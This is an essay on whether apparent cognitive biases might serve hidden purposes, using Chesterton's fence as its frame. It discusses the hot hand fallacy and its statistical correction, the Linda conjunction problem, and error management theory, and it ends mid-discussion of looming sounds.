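# Chesterton's Fence and Cognitive Biases: When to Treat an Apparent Error as a Possible Solution

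## Chesterton's fence and the study of cognitive biases

Chesterton's fence is the principle that nobody should remove a thing before understanding why it is there. The name comes from a passage by the English writer G. K. Chesterton (1874–1936), who had family life and social custom in mind. People have since applied it to laws, software and office procedures, and some apply it to cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists report in human judgement. An economist writing in the magazine Works in Progress counts more than 200 entries in Wikipedia's list of biases and related effects.

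People who discover a bias in themselves or others usually want to correct it. Chesterton's principle gives them a reason to hold off, because an apparent error may have a benefit they haven't noticed. It is less clear how strong this reason is, because Chesterton argued from facts about fences, and the most important of those facts is not true of minds.

### The two reformers

The passage opens "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of Chesterton's book *The Thing* (1929). Many people know only a one-line version, less exact than the original, about never taking a fence down until you know why it is there. *Taking a Fence Down*, from the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces that version to a 1945 notebook in which John F. Kennedy attributed it to Chesterton.

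In Chesterton's example, a fence or gate stands across a road. A reformer of "the more modern type" sees no use in it and proposes to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses, because someone who can't see the fence's use shouldn't remove it. He tells the first to go away and think. If the first reformer can come back and state the use, he may be allowed to destroy the fence.

Both men are reformers, and the second is not defending the fence. Chesterton allows that someone who has learned the fence's history may conclude that its purposes were bad from the start, have since become bad, or are no longer served. He thought Joan of Arc was especially justified in not wearing skirts because she knew why women wore them. His rule therefore requires reformers to find the fence's use before judging it, but they may still decide either to keep it or to remove it.

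Chesterton's reason for the rule is that somebody built the fence. It "did not grow there", sleepwalkers did not put it up, and escaped lunatics very probably didn't either. Whoever put it up expected it to be "a good thing for somebody", so a reformer who sees no use in it has most likely overlooked something. This is a modest claim, since the builder's reason may have been a poor one, and "somebody" may have been a landowner with a grudge against walkers.

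Chesterton puts the argument in terms of what is probable and improbable, so it is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a thing has a use. Let *m* be the probability that a search would miss the use if there were one. If nobody imagines uses where there are none, then after a search that finds nothing the probability of a use is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

To use invented numbers, if *p* is 0.95, as it might be for a fence, and the search misses half of all real uses, a fruitless search lowers the probability only to about 0.90, so the reformer's failure to see the use hardly matters. If *p* is 0.5, the same search lowers it to one third, and the failure matters a good deal. Going away to think lowers *m*, but most of the rule's force comes from *p*, which is high for Chesterton because someone built the fence.

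### What psychologists mean by a bias

The modern study of biases owes most to Tversky and Kahneman's (1974) *Science* article, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, which described three heuristics that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities. A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. Tversky and Kahneman gave the everyday example of judging distance. People treat a sharply outlined object as near and a blurred one as far. This rule works well enough on most days, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air.

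The three heuristics in the article work in a similar way. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class (representativeness), judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and estimate a number by starting from a number they already have and adjusting it (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman called these rules economical and usually effective, but said they lead to systematic and predictable errors.

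A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard of correctness. The standard is the rule of logic, probability or expected value that makes the judgement count as an error. Being systematic distinguishes a bias from an ordinary mistake. If a hundred people guess the distance to a hill on a hazy day and most of them guess too far, their guesses are biased. If their errors were scattered evenly on both sides of the true distance, there would be no bias, however bad the guesses.

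The standard is simple for the hill, since anyone can measure the distance, but other cases are harder. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish correspondence, which is agreement with the facts, from coherence, which is consistency with the axioms of probability or logic, so a person can be coherent and still be wrong. Studies of hindsight bias use a different standard, the person's own earlier estimate. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) give the example of a sceptic who doubted that Barack Obama would win in 2008 and who, after the election, remembers having thought it more likely than she did. Much of the list of biases depends on one standard, the economists' rational actor, who works out the best choice given his preferences and constraints and has the willpower to carry it out.

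Every report of a bias therefore combines an observation of what people did with a claim about what they should have done. The experiment supports only the observation. Haselton and colleagues question the claim. They argue that the mind evolved to solve problems of survival and reproduction, and that falling short of perfect logic, accuracy or financial return does not prove that it is badly designed. They also grant that people today may want to meet those standards anyway. That concession matters because a bias that evolved for another purpose can still lose people money.

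People who argue that a bias is useful often use terms from biology. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection spread because it helped organisms survive and reproduce. Lungs, which put oxygen into the blood, are a clear example. A by-product is a trait that has no benefit of its own and exists only because it comes with another trait. For example, blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries the oxygen, is red, but the colour itself has no benefit.

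A hidden purpose is a benefit, not obvious at first, that helps explain why a bias exists or persists. Sleep is a similar case in the body. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) point out that sleep has important but poorly understood functions besides saving energy, even though it seems to waste a third of life. They are therefore wary of drugs that let people get by on less sleep.

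A bias can have a hidden purpose without being an adaptation, since people also learn useful habits during their lives. Even removing a by-product can do harm. The redness of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin, but removing the haemoglobin to get rid of the colour would kill the patient. Hindsight bias may be a similar by-product. One explanation that Haselton and colleagues cite is that people update their memories when they learn how things turned out. If so, the false recollection is useless in itself, but it results from a process that keeps knowledge current, and correcting the bias might damage that process.

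### Nobody built a bias

Chesterton's argument starts from the fact that the fence did not grow there. He dismissed mindless origins as absurd for a fence, but they are normal for features of the mind, and nobody planned a bias or had a reason for it. The short modern definition on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, has the same difficulty. It says that reform should wait until the "reasoning" behind the existing state of affairs is understood, but there may have been no reasoning behind a bias.

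Two other differences make the analogy harder to apply. A reformer can find out how a fence arose, as Chesterton expected him to, by asking the farmer or looking up the deeds, but no archive records why human memory works as it does. A fence is also plainly there, whereas a bias exists only relative to a standard, and if the standard is wrong, there was no bias to explain.

A weaker argument survives. A process with no intentions can still keep what works and drop what doesn't, so if such a process shaped a bias, the bias's survival is some evidence that it is useful. Bhui and colleagues describe six such processes, ranging from thinking within a single decision to genetic evolution. They add that what remains will be the best only if the process is working effectively. They also mention a lingering worry in the field that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain anything as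 optimal. Natural selection, individual learning and culture are the most likely counterparts to the builder of Chesterton's fence, and they justify quite different degrees of confidence that a bias is useful.

Haselton and colleagues make the strong case for natural selection. They argue that humans live in a very wide range of environments, cooperate on a large scale, farm, and pass on a growing stock of knowledge, so it would be surprising if the human mind were deeply muddled. They accept that selection sometimes leaves real flaws, such as the backwards human retina, which produces a blind spot. But they hold that clear cases are rare, that even this eye works surprisingly well, and that real flaws in the mind will also be rare or fairly minor. They sort apparent biases into heuristics, effects of error management (where selection favoured the less harmful of two mistakes) and artefacts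 of how researchers run experiments.

This is almost as confident as Chesterton himself, and probably too confident. The success of the species is evidence about the mind as a whole, but it is poor evidence about any one tendency within it, which may have helped, made no difference, or done slight harm that other abilities outweighed. Selection can act on a trait only if individuals differ in it, pass the difference on to their offspring, and have more or fewer offspring because of it. It's hard to see how a tendency to misjudge sequences of coin flips could meet the last condition by itself, though a broader trait that it is part of might.

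The category of artefacts can also count against keeping a bias, because an artefact has no purpose to protect. Haselton and colleagues suggest that many of the most famous biases may fall into this category. Selection is also slow, so a benefit it once favoured may belong to conditions that no longer exist. Bhui and colleagues give a range of 2,000 to 20,000 years for the spread of the gene that lets adults digest milk.

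Learning is faster, and it works in the conditions that the person actually lives in, but its reliability depends on the feedback. Bhui and colleagues call an environment "kind" when feedback is complete, unbiased and prompt, and "wicked" when it is late, partial or misleading. In a kind environment, a cook who oversalts the soup finds out at dinner. In a wicked one, an employer who hires on the strength of a firm handshake never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, and can go on trusting handshakes for a whole career. Early bad luck misleads people in a similar way, because someone who has a bad first experience may never try again and so never discover that it was unusual.

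The presumption from learning is therefore fairly strong in kind environments and close to worthless in wicked ones. It has the advantage that researchers can usually find out which type of environment people learned in. Bhui and colleagues also report that errors of judgement tend to be larger when a problem is described once on paper, and smaller when people can practise and see results. There is more reason to treat a bias as a possible solution if it persists in experienced people with good feedback than if it has appeared only in questionnaires.

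Culture is the closest case to what Chesterton was writing about. Some customs began with people who gave their reasons, and others spread because people copied neighbours who seemed to be doing well. We can sometimes recover that history. Cultures also teach habits of judgement. "Waste not, want not", for example, is close to advice to honour sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. But a custom's survival shows only that people kept copying it, perhaps because it looked successful or because it suited whoever was teaching it. Bhui and colleagues call the general problem proxy failure, in which a process that pursues a goal through an imperfect stand-in drifts away from the goal. They add that less rational behaviour tends to grow when people have an incentive to reinforce what others are doing.

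None of this raises *p* close to 0.95 for a bias picked at random from a list of 200. The presumption seems fair for a tendency that appears in many populations and bears on things that mattered for survival, or for one that experts keep despite good feedback. There is hardly any presumption for an effect that one laboratory obtained with one set of written questions. Chesterton's instruction to look for a purpose still makes sense for minds, though with much less confidence of finding one.

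### Who has applied the rule to minds

The most direct application is *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, by the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2012). It defends loss aversion (preferring to avoid a loss over making an equal gain), the endowment effect (preferring what one has to what one might trade it for) and honouring sunk costs as sensible where people have forgotten the reasons for an earlier decision or know little about the value of what they are choosing between. In the sunk-cost case, Szabo avoids the problem of the missing builder because the fence is the earlier decision, which somebody made for a reason. The supposed bias is a habit of leaving such fences standing.

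Bostrom and colleagues write about medical enhancement of the body and brain, not biases of judgement. They quote the fence in a footnote as an analogue of their own question about evolved traits: if a change would be an improvement, why have humans not already evolved that way? They compare evolution to a great engineer and say the comparison is useful because of its limits, since people may hope to do better in the places where it fails. This is a more careful starting point than general trust in selection, because it shows a reformer what sort of evidence would justify going ahead.

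The economist Lionel Page makes the broadest claim. In *Optimally Irrational*, Page (2022) argues that apparent biases are good solutions to practical problems, and that many of the flaws behavioural economists have identified are adaptive. Because the claim covers many flaws but not all, it could be right about most biases and wrong about the one a reader is trying to correct, and only evidence about that bias can settle the matter. The economist Ken Binmore praises the book as the best he knows at joining evolutionary theory to economics, but he expects future research to undermine some of the claims on both sides of the debate. Collins (2024), who reviewed the book for *The Economic Record*, thought that a broad audience would find value in it, but that does not amount to support for its thesis.

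Researchers can also use the presumption without believing that biases are good for anyone. They need only assume that a bias has a cause worth finding. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), a philosopher at Brown University, suggests that scientists build models of ideal behaviour partly to find systematic gaps between the models and what people do. A gap can lead them to a limit that the model left out, such as a shortage of some mental resource. They then add the limit to the model, get a new ideal and look for the next gap.

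The first step in evaluating a particular bias is to confirm that it is an error by a fair standard. The next is to look for a purpose it might serve and test that account against more ordinary explanations. If a purpose is found, the investigator asks whom it serves and whether it still applies. Otherwise, the investigator decides how long to keep looking. Any correction comes last and should be easy to reverse, with a check on its effects.

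## Check that the apparent error is an error

A report that people are biased can be wrong in three ways. The standard may not fit the question, the measurement may be faulty, or people may have understood the question differently from the experimenter. It makes sense to check all three before looking for a hidden purpose, because explanations are easy to invent, even for an error that doesn't exist. For about thirty years, anyone could have offered a reason why sports fans see imaginary streaks, but it now seems that some of those streaks were real.

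### Whether the standard is right

Even with coins, the right standard depends on the exact question. Suppose someone thinks heads-heads-tails is likelier than three heads in a row. For exactly three flips she is wrong, since each pattern has a probability of 1/8. But she is right if she means that heads-heads-tails is likelier to appear somewhere in four flips, because 4 of the 16 possible sequences contain it and only 3 contain three heads in a row. In that case, an experimenter who marks her answer against 1/8 is using a correct rule for a different question.

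The hot hand fallacy has a similar problem. Most basketball players and fans believe that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. The psychologists who called this belief a fallacy compared players with a coin, whose chance of heads never changes. *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, questions whether this comparison is a sensible starting point. Players improve with practice, coaching and experience, so their chances of making a shot change over months and years, and there is no obvious reason for them to stay fixed over an afternoon.

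If no basketball player's shots are exactly as independent as coin flips, believing in streaks is not in itself a mistake. The mistake, if there is one, is overestimating how streaky players are. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) therefore separate three questions that people often confuse: whether basketball shooting is streaky at all, how streaky it is, and whether people overestimate it. Most of the dispute has been about the first question, although only the third is about a bias.

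### Whether the measurement is sound

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) began the research with a survey of 100 basketball fans at Cornell and Stanford. They asked about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61 percent of his shots after making one and 42 percent after missing one.

The three psychologists then looked for streaks in field goals (shots in open play) by nine Philadelphia 76ers, in free throws by nine Boston Celtics, and in an experiment. The experiment mattered most, because in a game the defence may guard a scoring player more closely, and he may try more difficult shots. Twenty-six players from Cornell's men's and women's teams took part. For each player, the experimenters found a distance from which the player made about half the shots. Most players then took 100 shots, changing position after each one, with small sums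 of money at stake.

On average, the players made 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that shooting was like coin tossing and that belief in the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that people expect even short random sequences to look well mixed, so they take an ordinary run of hits as a sign of more than chance. Their conclusion remained the academic consensus for three decades.

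Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in the comparison. The same calculation applied to flips of a fair coin would, on average, make heads appear less likely after a run of heads than after a run of tails.

Three flips are enough to see why. Someone flips a fair coin three times and, whenever a head comes up, writes down the result of the next flip. She then works out what share of the results she wrote down are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences.

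| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In the first two sequences she writes nothing down, so there is no share to work out. The average over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 percent, where nearly everyone expects 50.

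The coin is fair, and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The shortfall comes from calculating a share for each sequence and then averaging the shares. This gives HHH, which supplies two flips, the same weight as HTT, which supplies one. Heads that follow heads are concentrated in the sequences that supply more flips, so each of those heads counts for less. A researcher does the same thing when she calculates each player's percentage after a hit and then averages across players.

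For single heads the problem fades quickly as the sequence gets longer. If the coin lands heads with probability *p*, the expected share after a head in *n* flips is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)) − (1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1),

a formula for which *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) gives a short derivation. With three flips of a fair coin it comes to 2/3 − 1/4, which is 5/12 again. With 100 flips it is about 0.495, and nobody would worry about that. But the bias is much larger after longer runs. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 0.35. The Cornell analysis compared shots after three hits with shots after three misses, and the bias pushes the first figure down and the second up. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a perfectly steady 50 percent shooter taking 100 shots should appear to shoot 8 percentage points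 worse after hits than after misses.

The small positive gap at Cornell was therefore well above what coin tossing would produce. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Of the 25 players with figures for both situations, 19 shot better after hits, 5 of them by a statistically significant margin. Miller and Sanjurjo also ran a permutation test, which shuffles a player's hits and misses many times and compares the real gap with the gaps in the shuffled sequences. The shuffled sequences have the same bias, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The results were similar. A gap of 13 points is large. In the 2015–16 season of the NBA, the American professional league, 12 points separated the best three-point shooter from the median one.

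The same pattern appears in other data. In a repeat of the experiment with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, the correction changed the gap from −2 percentage points to +18. The corrected gap was 8 points in 28 years of the NBA's three-point contest, and 7 and 4 points in two other shooting experiments.

Ritzwoller and Romano accept the correction but doubt that the data support strong conclusions. In the Cornell experiment, the evidence comes largely from one man, listed as Shooter 109 in the dataset. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 of 17, then missed 15 of 18, then made 16 in a row. He is the only player whose record consistently differs from chance once they allow for having tested 26 people. Of the eight tests they ran on the whole group, four were significant with him included and only one without him.

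More generally, all the experiments are too small to detect a plausible hot hand reliably. Ritzwoller and Romano suppose that half of all players are streaky, and that these players' chances of making a shot rise by 3.8 percentage points after three makes and fall by as much after three misses. They regard this as generous, given how little NBA players differ from one another. Their formula implies that a researcher would need about 17,000 shots to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, but the Cornell players took 2,515. The original failure to find a hot hand was therefore weak evidence against one, and the corrected 13 points is a poor estimate of its size. Miller and Sanjurjo think their estimates are too low if anything, because three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot. They may be right, but their estimates still come from a small sample.

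Records of real games contain far more shots and suggest a smaller effect. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the economist Jeremy Arkes's study of free throws, which players take unguarded from a fixed line. He found that over one NBA season, making one free throw raised a player's chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *Hot Shots*, used twelve seasons and also found a small effect for free throws, and it more than doubled after longer streaks. For field goals, they found that one made shot did not change a player's chance of making the next, and that longer streaks lowered it. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, found that some players do have hot hands in games but that the average player does worse than expected after several makes.

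Lantis and Nesson later studied the three-point contest and found a hot hand only among shots from the same spot. In Wake Forest University's *‘Hot hand’ is real, but there’s a catch* (2023), Nesson says this helps reconcile the earlier results, presumably because free throws all come from one place and field goals don't. The finding would also mean that the hot hand is real but much narrower than commentators have in mind when they say a player is on fire.

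It is still unclear whether fans overestimate streakiness. The economist Daniel Benjamin made this point about Miller and Sanjurjo's work in 2019, and Ritzwoller and Romano could find no study that measured belief and streakiness on the same scale. They propose paying observers for accurate forecasts of each shot. People do seem able to detect some real streakiness. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets from the Cornell experiment, they found that players shot about 7 percentage points better when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players who had not watched the shooting test ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits in a row, and the rankings matched the test results fairly well.

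Free throws allow a rough comparison, which suggests that fans overestimate the effect of the previous shot. In the 1985 survey, fans thought a 70 percent free-throw shooter would make 74 percent after a make and 66 percent after a miss, a gap of 8 points. Arkes measured a gap of 2 to 3 points. One shot is only a rough sign of a hot hand, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the survey asked about exactly one previous shot. However, the survey was about an imaginary player, and its wording may have suggested that the previous shot mattered. It seems more likely than not that fans exaggerate a real effect, but nobody has shown this properly.

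### Whether people understood the question

The best-known dispute about wording concerns the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version, about 85 percent of the undergraduates chose the second answer.

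As a judgment of probability, this can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers. In general, the probability of *A* and *B* is never higher than the probability of *A* alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to representativeness, because Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

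The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer doubt that the students were answering a question about mathematical probability, though nobody in the dispute doubts the rule or the count of answers. In ordinary speech, "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. People usually assume that what they are told is relevant, and the description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is only about one group lying inside another. A sensible reader may conclude that the experimenter wants to know which account of Linda fits better, and the students gave a good answer to that question.

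Hertwig and Gigerenzer support this by rewording the problem. When it asks how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and feminists, far fewer people go wrong. They argue that "how many" is harder to misread than "how probable". But Tversky and Kahneman, who had noticed the same improvement in 1983, thought that counting helps people see that one group contains the other. Both explanations predict the improvement, so it doesn't show which is right.

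*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports joint experiments in which Hertwig and Kahneman tried to settle part of their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They tested Hertwig's claim that the fallacy disappears when the questions are about numbers. Where it had persisted, he thought some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" on an invitation means both groups. He proposed the clearer phrases "and are" and "who are". The fallacy survived the switch to numbers with every phrase as long as unrelated statements about Linda separated the two important ones. When the experimenters removed these filler items, it disappeared with Hertwig's phrases. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

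A larger repeat of the study favours Kahneman. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people under a plan registered in advance. They found the Linda effect again, and no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" produces it. But they found no effect for James, a second character from the 2001 study. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. In 2004, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson checked directly how people understood "and". Most took it to mean both things at once, and those people still tended to commit the fallacy.

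Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the question. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability. No forecaster saw both versions, so none could have taken the first to mean a break without an invasion. Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the 85 percent in the Linda problem, but people also make a real error.

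### Whether researchers see too many biases

Gigerenzer (2018) argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that cases like these are typical. His "bias bias" is a tendency among researchers to find biases even where there are none. One cause is failing to notice that small samples behave differently from large ones, as happened with the hot hand. Another is mistaking intelligent inferences for logical errors, which he thinks happened with the Linda problem.

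He also says that researchers mistake random error for systematic error. Suppose a woman's confidence in her answers is right on average but varies randomly from one answer to the next. If a researcher looks only at the answers she felt surest of, she will seem overconfident, because on most of those her confidence happened to be too high. If he looks at all her answers together, the apparent bias disappears.

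Gigerenzer adds that a review of the literature found little evidence that the supposed biases make people less healthy, wealthy or happy. In *The rationality wars*, a later personal account, he says that many of them are useful in the real world. He bases this claim on his work on simple rules.

The best reply is to run experiments that rule out the innocent explanations. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018) paid people for their answers and asked each person many different questions about the same data. An unusual but sensible reading of a question may explain one odd answer, but it is hard to find one that explains a whole set of inconsistent answers. They used this method to separate errors about random samples from rational alternatives and to measure the size of the errors. One error was the belief that small samples closely resemble the population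 they come from. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky attributed the same error to basketball fans, but the evidence for the general tendency is stronger than the evidence for this most famous example.

Miller and Sanjurjo's discovery is awkward for Gigerenzer too. They report that almost every researcher and student they asked expected the share of heads after a head to be one half. That is a systematic error about small samples, common even among people trained in statistics, and it misled a whole field for thirty years. The lack of evidence that such errors do harm, which Gigerenzer points to, may be a good reason to leave them alone, but it doesn't make the answers correct.

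His charge is a reason for some suspicion of any single report of a bias, especially if it depends on a particular wording or way of averaging, but not for assuming that the whole list is an artefact.

### What to do after each verdict

If there was no error, the inquiry stops, and any advice that relied on the supposed error should be reconsidered. A coach who has ignored streaks since reading about the 1985 study has no good reason to ignore them completely. But a belief may be only partly correct. Fans are right that some players have hot hands, but they may still be wrong about how much difference a hot hand makes.

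Sometimes the error appears only in the laboratory task, and the remedy is to rewrite the question rather than try to change how people reason. It is still worth checking whether anyone faces the same task outside the laboratory. A patient reading a leaflet about side effects may be as confused by "probability" as a student answering the Linda problem, and the leaflet would be clearer if it gave the number of patients in 100 who have each side effect.

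If the error is real, it should still appear when the standard is fair, the measurement is sound and the question is reworded, and ideally when people have something to gain from being right. It also helps to record the error's size and direction. Both are needed to look for a purpose, because a tendency to err in one direction may be useful if the opposite mistake would do more harm.

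## Ask whether one kind of mistake costs more than the other

Someone who hears a rustle in long grass might jump away from nothing or stay put beside a snake. The first mistake wastes a little energy and the second may kill her, so she does well to jump at most rustles. An observer who counted her mistakes would find that nearly all were false alarms, and might report a bias.

### How small a chance is worth acting on

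Let *p* now be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, with each cost measured against the right response in the same situation. If she jumps, she pays *F* only when there is no snake, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she stays, she pays *M* only when there is one, so her expected cost is *pM*. Jumping is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

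*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, and she should act on whichever possibility is more likely. If a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 percent. Alarms at exactly that level are false 99 times in 100, yet acting on them does no more harm on average than ignoring them. Stronger signs of danger are right more often, so the share of false alarms over a lifetime will be below 99 percent, but it can come close if most of the signs are faint.

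*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a lion that may be nearby. Running away uses 100 calories whether or not the lion is there, and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000 calories, so running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. (This is the same formula with *F* = 100 and *M* = 9,900, because someone who wrongly stays still saves the 100 calories.) A smoke alarm that never went off for burnt toast would probably miss some fires, and Nesse uses the same principle to explain why panic, coughing and vomiting are so often unnecessary in healthy people.

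The best policy can therefore produce more mistakes than a neutral one. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, illustrate this with a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat is worse than leaving chaff behind, the operator should turn the blower down, even though a higher speed would sort more material correctly.

### Error management theory

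Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied this reasoning to the evolution of the mind. They proposed that selection favours making the less serious of two mistakes more often in order to avoid the more serious one. The theory applies to judgements that people had to make under uncertainty, that affected survival or reproduction, and in which one mistake was consistently worse than the other. It depends on the consequences our ancestors faced, which may differ from today's.

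In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) considered an animal that has to tell snakes from sticks. They assumed nine sticks for every snake, a loss of 1 for a false alarm and a loss of up to 50 for a miss. If the loss from a miss is 50, the animal should back away once the probability of a snake exceeds 1/51, so it should avoid even an object that is almost fifty times likelier to be a stick. If the loss is only 1, the threshold rises to one half. Because snakes are rare, the animal then needs strong evidence before it moves, and it will miss some snakes.

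The theory can therefore explain boldness as well as caution, depending on which mistake does more harm. Haselton and Buss used it to predict opposite biases in courtship. They argued that a missed chance to reproduce was worse for an ancestral man than a rejection, so men should overestimate women's sexual interest. They also argued that women should underestimate men's commitment, because being deserted with a child was worse for an ancestral woman than a delay in accepting a faithful partner.

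*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) reports a similar advantage in a model of very simple animals, with an escaping jellyfish as the example. A threshold that favours fleeing can make up for poor sense organs, because it limits failures to flee, the more harmful mistake, even while the total number of mistakes stays high.

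*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) finds the same logic in work on animal foraging, medicine, international relations and Pascal's wager, and suggests that most if not all psychological biases fit it. Its reason is that two mistakes will almost never have been equally harmful over evolutionary time. That is probably true, but it applies to every judgement, so it can't show that unequal harm explains any particular bias. Researchers have argued longest over two cases, one from courtship and one from hearing.

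### Men's estimates of women's interest

In 1982 the psychologist Antonia Abbey had pairs of strangers, one man and one woman, talk briefly while hidden observers watched. The male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. Haselton and Buss, whose first two studies had 217 and 289 participants, found that men thought a given dating behaviour showed more sexual intent than women said it would show in themselves. Perilloux (2015) notes that this difference disappeared when the men imagined their own sister on a date with someone else. This fits the theory well, since a man loses no chance to reproduce by misjudging his sister's feelings about another man.

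Such comparisons usually rely on what women say to establish what the woman really wanted. Perilloux and Kurzban (2015), in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?*, point out that nobody can measure a woman's intentions directly, so the same gap would appear if men were right and women understated their interest. Their first study reproduced the usual gap. In the second, they paid men for accurate answers, but the men's ratings stayed as high. In the third, they asked women about other women. According to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Psychology Study Questions Theory That Men Overestimate Women's Sexual Interest*, men and women drew roughly the same conclusions about what a woman's behaviour meant, and only women's ratings of themselves were lower. In a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Are Women More Open to Sex Than They Admit?*, Perilloux and Kurzban suggest that women may not know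 their own intentions or may answer with concern for how others will see them.

Damian Murray and four colleagues, including Haselton, replied in 2017 with a preregistered study designed to test the two accounts against each other. They concluded that men do overestimate women's intent. Chicago Policy Review's *Sexual Adaptation and Miscommunication in the Age of #MeToo* discusses the study but describes this research as too premature to guide policy. *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* (Dolan, 2021) describes a later study that found no overestimation by men and attributed the earlier results to flawed methods.

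Speed-dating gives a somewhat better standard, because each person rates a real partner who also reports their own interest. Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest*, studied 586 men and 640 women this way. Men tended to overestimate their partners' interest and women to underestimate it. But the difference became negligible once the researchers controlled for each rater's own interest in the partner and openness to casual sex. Men may have assumed that their partners felt as they did. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Just Not That Into You*, Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias may be part of a broader habit of assuming that other people think like oneself, rather than a special adaptation. Selection could still have made use of that habit, but the speed-dating results can be explained without assuming that it did.

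The gap between men's ratings and women's reports seems well established. It is less certain that the men are the ones in error, and even less certain that natural selection produced the error because one kind of mistake had worse consequences than the other.

### Approaching sounds

The second case has a better standard, since an experimenter knows where a loudspeaker is. Listeners asked to judge when an approaching sound will reach them tend to say it has arrived while it is still some distance away. The psychologist John Neuhoff also moved loudspeakers along cables and found that people judged approaching sounds to be closer than receding sounds at the same distance. He argued that getting ready too early for an approaching object does little harm, while getting ready too late may do a great deal.

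There is some evidence that the effect is larger when a miss would do more harm. *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds* (Neuhoff, Long and Worthington, 2012) found that listeners in poor physical condition responded sooner and left a larger margin of safety than fitter listeners. Less fit people would take longer to get out of the way, so a late warning would be more dangerous for them.

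Neuhoff (2016), in *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, tested how people judge speed. In the first experiment, 77 people listened through headphones to simulated sources moving at about 34, 45 or 56 miles per hour. On average, they judged the approaching sounds to be moving at 39 miles per hour and the receding ones at 32. In the second, each of 200 people heard only one direction, so they couldn't guess what was being compared, and the averages were 36 and 28. Neuhoff takes this as further support for error management. But the true average was about 45, so listeners underestimated both kinds of sound, though approaching ones by less. Neuhoff warns that people are poor at putting speeds into numbers and relies only on the difference between the two directions. That difference could mean that people hear approaching sounds more accurately, without erring on the side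 of safety.

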